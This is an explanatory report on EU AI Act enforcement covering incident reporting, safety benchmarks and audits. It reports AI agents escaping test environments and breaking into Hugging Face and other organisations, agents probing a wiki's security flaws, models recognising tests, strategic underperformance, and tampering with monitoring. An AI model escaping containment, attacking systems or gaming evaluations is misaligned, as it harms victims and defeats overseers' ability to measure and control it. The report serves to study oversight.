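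The AI Office's record so far looks most like that of a small office working carefully, and perhaps too slowly, under a law with unclear limits. Four months is also short by the standards of EU enforcement.

### How quickly the EU enforced earlier digital laws

The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent because the Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and relies on national authorities to enforce it.

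| Case | First formal step | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, under the Digital Services Act | Request for information, 12 October 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | Almost 26 months |
| TikTok Lite, under the Digital Services Act | Proceedings, 22 April 2024 | Binding commitment to withdraw a rewards programme, 5 August 2024 | 3.5 months |
| Grok on X, under the Digital Services Act | Proceedings, January 2026 | None by 3 December 2026 | More than 10 months so far |
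| Google in France, under the GDPR | Complaints, May 2018 | €50 million fine, 21 January 2019 | About 8 months |
| Twitter in Ireland, under the GDPR | Inquiry, January 2019 | €450,000 fine, December 2020 | About 23 months |

If the AI Office moved at the pace of the X case, it would issue its first fine in October 2028. The first official evaluations of the office are due in August 2028, and there might be no fines by then even if it had worked as fast as the team enforcing the Digital Services Act. The lack of a fine by December 2026 is almost no evidence of passivity. The lack of formal proceedings is slightly stronger evidence, because the Commission opened them against X about ten weeks after its first request, whereas the AI Office had not visibly done so after fourteen weeks.

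The TikTok case shows that a commitment can change a product much sooner than a fine. The company had just launched an app that gave users vouchers for watching videos, and the Commission worried that it was addictive, particularly for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later promised never to bring them back in the EU. It gave up little, since the programme was new and ran in only two EU countries. Withdrawing its main model would cost an AI developer much more, so a quick commitment is more likely on a narrow matter, such as giving outside testers more time.

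Christoph expects the AI Act to avoid the fragmentation that slowed GDPR enforcement, which depends on authorities in 27 countries, some of them short of staff. But when there are several regulators, others can sometimes act if one does not. France could fine Google early because the company's Irish office did not yet control the data processing in question, which left other national authorities free to act. Only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for frontier models, so no national authority can step in if it hesitates.

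Enforcement under the Digital Services Act is also a reason not to treat formal action as evidence of lower risk. X had been under investigation for two years when, in late 2025, its users began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that people generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in this way. By then, X had already faced requests, proceedings and preliminary findings, and it was fined around the same time.

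The law also requires X to assess its own risks every year, much as the Code requires Model Reports. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Anyone at the Commission who checked only whether each chapter was complete would have missed the most important omission, which was Grok. The AI Office could make the same mistake with a Model Report that thoroughly assesses the chat version of a model but leaves out the agent built on it.

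### Whether to escalate or keep talking

The open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain calls for the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use the full escalation ladder. The letter is addressed to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, also signed it, as did researchers including Stuart Russell.

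The signatories argue that the risk has changed faster than the oversight. They say that this year's models gained dangerous abilities to attack computer systems, and that some attacked European systems after escaping their developers' control. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories also expect full enforcement to benefit European companies, and they support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

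The European Commission prefers to start with dialogue. It says that since 2025 its technical dialogues have helped developers improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and it planned to intensify these dialogues after August. An engineer may well describe a failed test more frankly in a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have edited. Dialogue also takes fewer resources, which matters because the AI Office has few specialists, and a premature case that failed in court would weaken the office for years. But the Commission has not published examples of the improvements, so outsiders cannot check its claim.

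In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite showed how the two approaches can support each other. They proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and move step by step to harsher measures when a company doesn't respond. The threat of the next step ends most cases early, but only if the company believes the regulator will follow through. Christoph similarly argues that if the AI Office's first dialogues end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them.

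The argument for early evaluations is much stronger than the argument for early fines, because the Commission can carry out an evaluation without accusing anyone. If the experts found that the safeguards worked, the Commission would have its first independent evidence that dialogue was enough, and if they found serious weaknesses, it would have the grounds it needs to demand stronger safeguards. An evaluation would also provide the verification requested in the letter, which dialogue alone can't provide.

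| Supervisory act | Public record by 3 December 2026 | Evidence about risk | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | Under way since 2025 | Weak unless a test or safeguard changes afterwards | That dialogues take place, but not their results |
| General request for information | August 2026 | Very weak, since a passive regulator could send one too | The subjects, but not the recipients or replies |
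| Questions about specific incidents | 6 November 2026, to OpenAI and Anthropic | Moderate if the replies show changes in practice | The recipients and main questions, but not the replies |
| Revision of a Model Report at the AI Office's request | None known | Strong if it brings new tests or safeguards, none if only the wording changes | Perhaps a delayed launch or a new summary |
| Evaluation of a model | None known | Strong for the risks tested, if the experts had enough time and access | Nothing, unless the Commission or the developer publishes it |
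| Binding commitment | None known | Moderate if the AI Office can measure and check it | Perhaps an announcement |
| Interim measure | None known | Shows that the Commission suspects an urgent danger | Probably a blocked or suspended release |
| Corrective measure | None known | Shows a problem, and a repeated test can show whether the risk fell | A withdrawal would be obvious, a new safeguard might not be |
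| Fine | None known | Shows a past breach, but not that the developer has become safer | Probably an announcement or a court case |

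## Serious incidents and their disclosure

In November the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their models had caused, although the Act already requires developers to report serious ones. Incident reports are the closest the Act comes to producing direct evidence of harm. But they are easy to misread, because the number of reports depends on how hard developers look for incidents and how willing they are to admit them.

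### What developers have to report, and how fast

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty does not require developers to tell the public.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

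- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A hack of another company's computers is not on this list, but it might still qualify if it seriously damaged property or exposed personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is clearer, because it sets a separate reporting deadline for cyber breaches.

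| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

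The reporting period starts when the signatory learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Suppose Tern breaks into a furniture maker's network on 1 March and its developer traces the attack on 20 April. The report is due on 25 April, eight weeks after the attack. A developer with better monitoring would have had to report much sooner.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. A root cause analysis can come later. The signatory updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then has 60 days to submit a final version. The Commission issued a standard form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious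 incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The threshold for a "serious" breach is still unclear. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incident reporting covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55. Christoph pointed out in February 2026 that the criteria were still partly unspecified. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that developers had to report the Hugging Face attack but might not have to report future incidents.

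### Near misses and accidents during testing

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report near misses on their own, but their report on a serious incident includes any related pattern of near misses. They also have to update a Model Report if a near miss materially undermines their reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a near miss can also trigger an early review of the safety framework.

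In each case the developer decides whether the near miss matters enough to disclose. Suppose an agent running on Tern gets out of its test environment and tries several passwords on a bank's server, but none of them work. The developer could fix the flaw that let the agent out, conclude that its risk assessment still holds and tell nobody. Another developer whose test environment has the same flaw would not be warned, and its agent might guess the password.

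Whether developers must report accidents during internal testing is a harder legal question. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) mentions lawyers who rely on this exemption. But under Recital 115 of the Act's preamble, developers should report serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*), and the Code applies to a model's entire lifecycle. A recital can't override an article, though, and the Code is voluntary, so a developer that refused to report a test accident would have an arguable case.

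Its case would be much weaker if the model was already on sale when the accident happened. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) names two commercial Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal one. The exemption fits the internal model best. If a court upheld the exemption broadly, developers could stop reporting most test accidents, and the number of reports would fall without safety improving.

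### How insiders and other companies can report

A developer's silence about an incident matters less if someone else can tell the AI Office. The office launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page explains that they can send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names.

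Since 2 August 2026 whistleblowers have also had legal protection against retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reports. The directive works through member states' laws, so it may do little for an engineer in San Francisco, where many of the people who would know about an incident work. The Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

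Companies that build AI systems on another developer's model can use a separate channel, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), to complain that the developer has broken its duties, including the duty to report incidents. They have to identify themselves, give reasons and sign the form, which a small company that depends on the developer might hesitate to do.

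Victims without such a commercial link can use neither channel. The general form described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* doesn't accept complaints about the duties of model developers. Someone whose website Tern's agents have damaged therefore has no dedicated form, unless they also build products on Tern. They can still contact the developer or write to the AI Office, and the Code requires signatories to tell outsiders about any direct reporting channels.

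### What happened in 2026

In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, which had detected the attack, announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

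OpenAI's report was due by 25 July under the Code's five-day deadline. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that the company notified the AI Office of the attack, but the date is not public. When reporters asked about another incident in September, a Commission spokesman declined to say when OpenAI's report had arrived.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* attributes the breaches to a configuration error that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reports that the earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the announcement. It is unclear how long Anthropic took to discover the breaches and how long it spent investigating them.

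On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is modest evidence that the Act changed what developers do, since the Commission could not yet fine anyone for silence, but both companies knew that it would be able to within days. The officials' statement shows that Anthropic gave notice, but not that it filed a formal report.

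Two other cases involving OpenAI's agents are more worrying, because outsiders discovered them. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to leave results and hints for one another. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), and some of the agents tested the site's security flaws. Other researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a security flaw.

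| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | First made public by | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role later in July | Yes, date not public |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July | Private notice before 30 July; no confirmed formal report |
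| DseWiki (OpenAI) | 11 May–2 July | Unclear | Outside researchers, by 7 September | Sources conflict, probably none |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | Outside researchers, 11 September | None by 18 September |

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki case to the Commission. When asked about the website, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and ABC Color took him to mean a report on DseWiki. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the case. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face, which would reconcile the two accounts.

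OpenAI may not have broken the rules by staying silent about RubyGems. If the case was a serious breach and the company first learned of it from the researchers, its report was due on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article. But the developer initially decides what is serious, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the word narrowly. To get comparable reports from all developers, the AI Office would have to say whether an attempted intrusion counts as serious.

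### Why reports can rise while incidents fall

The AI Office only hears about an incident from the developer if the developer detects it and then decides to report it. On average,

reports = incidents × share detected × share reported.

Suppose developers have 40 serious incidents in the first year of enforcement. They detect half of them and report 30% of those, so the AI Office receives 40 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6 reports. By the third year, incidents have fallen to 30, but developers detect 70% and report 80% of those, so the office receives 30 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 17 reports. Reports have nearly tripled while incidents have fallen by a quarter. These figures are invented, but better monitoring and stricter enforcement would both push real figures in this direction.

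Reports can also fall while incidents rise. If incidents rose to 60 while developers detected 40% and reported 20% of those, the office would receive about five reports, one fewer than in the first year. An official who saw only the totals would conclude that safety had improved slightly.

The number of reports can differ from the number of incidents. An incident that takes ten weeks to resolve produces at least four documents: an initial report, updates after about four and eight weeks, and a final report. But the Code also lets a signatory cover several similar incidents in one report. act legal found no clear field on the Commission's form for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, so the types are not easy to tell apart.

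Hospitals have had trouble with unreported incidents for decades. David Classen and colleagues measured the problem in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (2011), using the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals. Reviewers searched each record for signs of harm caused by medical care, such as an antidote to an overdose, and then read further to see what had gone wrong. With this and two other methods, the team found 393 harmful events. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four of them, or about 1%. If staff had reported eight, the number of reports would have doubled with no change in the harm to patients.

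More incident reports can be a good sign. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) compared 148 English hospitals and found that those with higher reporting rates tended to score better on a staff survey of safety culture and have better risk management ratings. It found no link between reporting rates and death rates, so a high rate seems to show that staff are willing to report incidents, not that patients are safer.

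Aviation has done more than hospitals to encourage reporting. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer sends its incident report to the office that can fine it. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that is weaker than a promise not to punish. However, if developers had immunity, a company could use a prompt report to escape the consequences of real negligence.

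### Measures that are harder to misread

The AI Office could start by measuring the delay between a developer's discovery of an incident and its report. This delay has some bearing on risk, because a prompt report gives other companies more time to fix the same vulnerability. However, developers largely control the date on which they "discover" something. An engineer might suspect on Monday that Tern was behind an attack, while the company's lawyers don't accept it until Friday. Measuring from the start of the incident would stop developers from shortening the recorded delay in this way. It would also penalise poor monitoring, which the Code's deadlines don't. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered its role nine days after the attack began, and any delay in telling the Commission would add to that.

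Another useful measure is the share of incidents that outsiders reveal first. Developers can't easily manipulate it, and anyone can calculate it from public sources. For the three OpenAI incidents in the table, the share is 100% if Hugging Face is credited with disclosing one of them first, and two-thirds if OpenAI is. For Anthropic it is zero. There are too few incidents to rank the two companies, and the share also depends on where researchers look. OpenAI disclosed other cases of unexpected behaviour itself on 16 September, which would lower its share if they were serious enough to count.

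With more incidents, the overlap between what insiders and outsiders find could even give an estimate of how many both have missed. Biologists count fish in this way: they mark some, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose a developer finds 12 incidents and outside researchers independently find 8, of which 4 are on both lists. The developer has found half of the researchers' incidents, so its 12 are presumably about half of the total:

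12 × 8 / 4 = 24.

The two lists together contain 16 different incidents, which leaves about 8 that neither group has found. The true number is probably higher, because both groups find conspicuous incidents more easily, which inflates the overlap between their lists. But even a rough estimate of the share of incidents detected would make the number of reports much easier to interpret.

A failure that recurs after the developer claims to have fixed it is strong evidence that the fix didn't work. OpenAI's agents were already misusing DseWiki and targeting RubyGems in May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed and investigated the earlier activity, it might have tightened its controls before the July attack. That attack repeated the May failure if the failure is defined broadly, as "agents interfered with outside systems without permission", but it may not have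 if the definition is as narrow as "agents exploited this particular gap in the test network". A developer would prefer the narrow definition, so the AI Office should decide whether an incident is a repeat.

Changes to safeguards after an incident come closest to showing that risk has fallen, but only if they address the cause of the incident. Signatories have to tell the AI Office what they have done or intend to do, so the office can check whether they did it. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. That might raise the share of incidents it reports, but it wouldn't stop an agent from escaping. If Tern's developer says it has cut its test machines off from the internet, the office could ask experts to run agents on those machines and see whether any escape.

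Such changes are harder to credit to the Act. OpenAI had good reasons to improve its containment after July whatever the EU did, including bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits. Both companies also paused some training or testing after the attacks. To separate the Act's effect from publicity's, the AI Office could compare incidents that made headlines with ones that only the office knew about. If developers fixed the causes of the unpublicized incidents just as thoroughly, publicity would be a less likely explanation.

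### Why a year without a catastrophe proves little

The harms that most concern the Act's supporters, such as an engineered epidemic or a permanent loss of control over a model, may not have happened by the time anyone evaluates the law. Their absence would be very weak evidence that the Act works. Suppose the annual probability of a catastrophe is 2% without the Act and 1% with it (both figures are invented). The probability of three years without a catastrophe is then 0.98³ ≈ 94% without the Act and 0.99³ ≈ 97% with it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so three years without a catastrophe would raise an estimated 40% probability that the Act works to only about 41%.

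The absence of catastrophes would have to last about 227 years to reach a likelihood ratio of 10, and by then both the models and the risk would have changed beyond recognition. Three years without a catastrophe also don't show that the risk is low. Even if the annual probability of a catastrophe were as high as 63%, there would still be a 5% chance of three years without one.

Nuclear regulators have a partial solution. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied precursors, which are events at power plants that could have damaged the reactor core if other things had also gone wrong. For each event, its engineers estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed. A plant where a backup generator fails to start during a power cut has come closer to core damage than one where the generator fails on a normal day, although neither has an accident. The AI Office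 could analyse the break-in at Hugging Face in the same way, by asking which safeguards stopped the agents from doing worse and how reliable those safeguards were. It would need reports of near misses, and it receives only some of these under the Code.

The estimates would also be much rougher than for a reactor, whose parts engineers have tested for decades. And the precursors must have the same causes as the accidents they are used to predict. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had taken its falling rate of workplace injuries as a sign that its plants were safe. An inquiry led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found this was a mistake, because slips and falls have different causes from explosions. A drop in minor chatbot incidents could mislead the AI Office in the same way if agents were getting out of their test environments more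 often.

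## Tests of the models and outside audits

Researchers can learn about a model's risk before an accident happens by sending it dangerous requests under controlled conditions, counting how often it helps, and repeating the count on later models. Such a test measures risk more directly than a safety framework or a tally of incidents does. But a score can improve for reasons unrelated to safety, and the published scores that best match the Code's categories cover only one point in time, September 2026.

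### A public index of the Code's four risks

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents that snapshot, the Systemic Risk Index, which the organisation EuroSafeAI hosts online. The researchers sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into the Code's four risks, then ran them on 18 models from nine developers.

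Each model first gets an item as published, but this result serves only as a comparison because the model may have memorised the item. The researchers then reword the item, switch it between formal and casual language, reframe the request, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, another AI model writes a workplace scenario around the request, with a job description for the tested model, invented documents and pressure to finish the task. One item asks for an AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused the plain request but complied when the scenario presented it as work for a consulting firm.

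Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The average score uses all the altered versions of an item, while the worst-case score uses only the version on which the model did worst. The gap between the two scores ranges from 14.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 36.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B looks as safe as Google's Gemma 4 on the average score, where both get 72 points, but its worst-case score is 36 and Gemma's is 50.

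Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model answers each of five versions of an item safely 90% of the time, independently, its average score is 90%, but it answers all five safely for only about 59% of items (0.9⁵). Worst-case scoring is still the more realistic measure of misuse, since a criminal can also try five times. However, adding more versions next year would lower every score even if no model had changed.

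| Developer | Overall (worst case) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 |
| xAI | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 |
| Google | 50.9 | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 |
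| Meta | 33.9 | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 |

xAI comes third here, although the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for its practices. A company with poor governance can evidently sell a model that refuses many dangerous requests.

The table omits the developers' most powerful models. Anthropic's entries are Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, not Mythos 5, and Llama 3.1 8B is far below the Act's compute threshold. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, graded the answers that had no fixed answer key, and those two companies came first and second. The graders agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but this check covered only 95 answers, five of them on loss of control. A human judge found that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested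 the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did, so some of the worst scores may come from items whose meaning had changed.

### Combining safety with capability

Visitors to the dashboard can choose how much a model's capability counts against it. The combined score is

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general index of capability, and w is the weight on capability, from 0 to 1. For a model with a safety score of 70, a capability of 50 and equal weights (w = 0.5), the result is

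√(70 × 50) = √3,500 ≈ 59.

If its successor scores 75 for safety and 60 for capability, the combined score falls from 59 to √(75 × 40) ≈ 55, even though the developer improved the safeguards. The successor would have needed a safety score of 87.5 to stay at 59. The formula is sensible in principle, because a more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail. But the user picks the weight, and no data connect the result to actual harm.

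Emmerson and colleagues say that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. They accept that experts may disagree about which benchmarks belong to which risk, that invented scenarios can't reproduce real use, and that the scores will go out of date as developers change their models. Coverage is also uneven. The dashboard lists eleven tests under manipulation, including one that asks the model to name a nationality's role models, but only one set of multiple-choice questions under loss of control. Those questions ask whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face might have answered them all correctly.

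### How much of the Code public benchmarks cover

A year earlier, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, counted how many benchmark questions bear on the Code's risks. They chose five benchmarks that large developers cite in their reports and added a newer one, for a total of 194,955 questions. A Gemini model labelled each question with the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

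| Risk | Related questions | Share of all questions | Questions that test the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons or materials |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on attacking computer systems |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

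The 88% figure for manipulation is far too high. It consists mostly of questions about facts and social bias, which count because a model that gets a fact wrong might mislead people. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control concern misalignment with human intentions, and most of those come from philosophy exams, which don't test whether a model would disable its own monitoring.

The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that developers also commission confidential evaluations. The Systemic Risk Index shows that public tests of dangerous cyber and weapons requests exist, so the gap in those areas was partly due to which benchmarks developers chose to report. Coverage of loss of control has improved much less. The index has one benchmark for it, which measures what a model prefers, not whether the model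 can evade oversight or copy itself.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside expert's study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) considers cyber benchmarks fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. He nevertheless proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability to decide which models carry the Act's extra duties, because a model with modest general abilities could be unusually likely to help with an attack. Every general-purpose model would undergo quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, and capability tests that need few resources. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for high-risk uses would go on to resource-intensive tests of particular risks. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

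A benchmark used in this way would help decide which developers the AI Office supervises, but it wouldn't measure whether the supervision works. It would also give developers a reason to make a model look weaker than it is, which Vanschoren calls strategic underperformance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already creates a similar incentive. A signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for a given risk if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks. The signatory can then skip outside evaluation for that risk.

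### Why a better score may not mean lower risk

Developers train their models on internet text, which can include the benchmarks. A model that has seen a question in training may refuse it from memory but still answer a similar one. Rewording the questions partly guards against this. In the Systemic Risk Index, the four simple alterations changed every model's score by less than 4 points, which is mildly reassuring. But a model that had learned to refuse a request would probably refuse a paraphrase too.

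The workplace scenarios changed the scores much more, and in both directions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash fell from 81 to 64, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 86 to 91. Perhaps Claude responds more cautiously when a request includes realistic detail. It may also have detected that the detail was artificial.

A model that can recognise tests can distort the trend in their results. Suppose Tern helps with 10% of dangerous requests in real use, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. If the next version behaves no better in real use but recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 1%, a fall of three-quarters with no change in the real risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories to the Code must guard against this by using methods that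 minimise deception by the model and draw out its full abilities, for example by giving it more computing time and better tools.

Developers can also choose which results to report. In the Systemic Risk Index, Google scores 97 on HarmBench's requests for help with chemical or biological harm, the best of all nine developers. On SOSBench, which asks for more specific help with chemical or biological weapons, Google scores 25. A company that published only the HarmBench result would badly mislead readers, even though the result was accurate.

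Even a real improvement in safety test scores may come from general progress in AI. Prandi and colleagues cite research on "safetywashing", which found that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's overall ability rather than deliberate work on safety. A more capable model may be better at spotting a dangerous request, but it can also do more harm if it complies. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate. Vanschoren reports that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR has since measured faster growth. Safeguards that improve only slightly each year may not keep up with this growth in capability.

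### One model's risk and the total

The Act supervises models one at a time, but Europeans face the risk from all of them together. For misuse, a simple version of the total is

successful attempts = the sum, over all models, of attempts × success rate.

As an invented example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to use Tern for an attack, and 30% get past its classifier, for 300 successes. The developer improves the classifier and the rate falls to 4%, but Tern becomes more popular and attempts rise to 5,000, which gives 200 successes. Another 300 criminals switch to a model that anyone can download and make one attempt each, of which 80% succeed, adding 240. Although each attempt to misuse Tern is now much less likely to succeed, total successes have risen from 300 to 440.

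An average across developers can mislead for the same reason, since criminals choose which model to use. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon has more reason to choose Mistral's model, which scored 9, than Anthropic's, which scored 86, provided that Mistral's is capable enough to be useful. The industry's average could improve for years while a low-scoring model remained available to them.

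Under the Code's test for similarly safe models, a signatory compares each new model with one earlier model, so ten models could each pass and together create far more opportunities for harm than the earlier model did. To estimate the total, the AI Office would need usage figures as well as test results, including for models from developers that haven't signed the Code.

### What outside auditors can verify

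A test of a model can't reveal whether its developer ignored a bad result or keeps a more dangerous model for internal use. Someone has to examine the company to find that out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor sees and how much the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can find | What an auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
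|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly through an API | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, obvious failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with test logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Careless safety work, cherry-picked results, broken release rules | Problems outside the sampled areas, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
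| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

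An auditor at level 1 could attack Tern's classifier for three weeks and report the success rate, but she would have to take the developer's word that she had tested the version on sale. At level 2, she could check that with a statistical signature of the model's behaviour. She could also read the logs and learn that the company's own testers had spent only two days on the classifier, then ask the staff who approved the launch whether anyone had objected. Level 2 is therefore the lowest level at which an outsider could reliably tell whether a developer follows its written safety framework.

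In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from such a rule, though their account of what a cheap audit misses does not read as promotion.

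If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may be lenient to win next year's contract, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. The proposal would require another source of funding at level 3 and recommends research on alternatives for the lower levels. It also warns that audits could become box-ticking, much as Power observed in British public life.

An audit can also become outdated within days if the developer changes the model, its safeguards or the tools connected to it. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold. Slow-moving matters such as governance would need a review once or twice a year, a new release or serious incident would trigger another, and software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously. The share of models on sale with a still-valid audit would therefore be a better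 indicator than the number of completed audits.

### What the Code requires of independent evaluation

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A signatory is exempt if the model is a similarly safe model, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could matter a good deal because qualified people are scarce.

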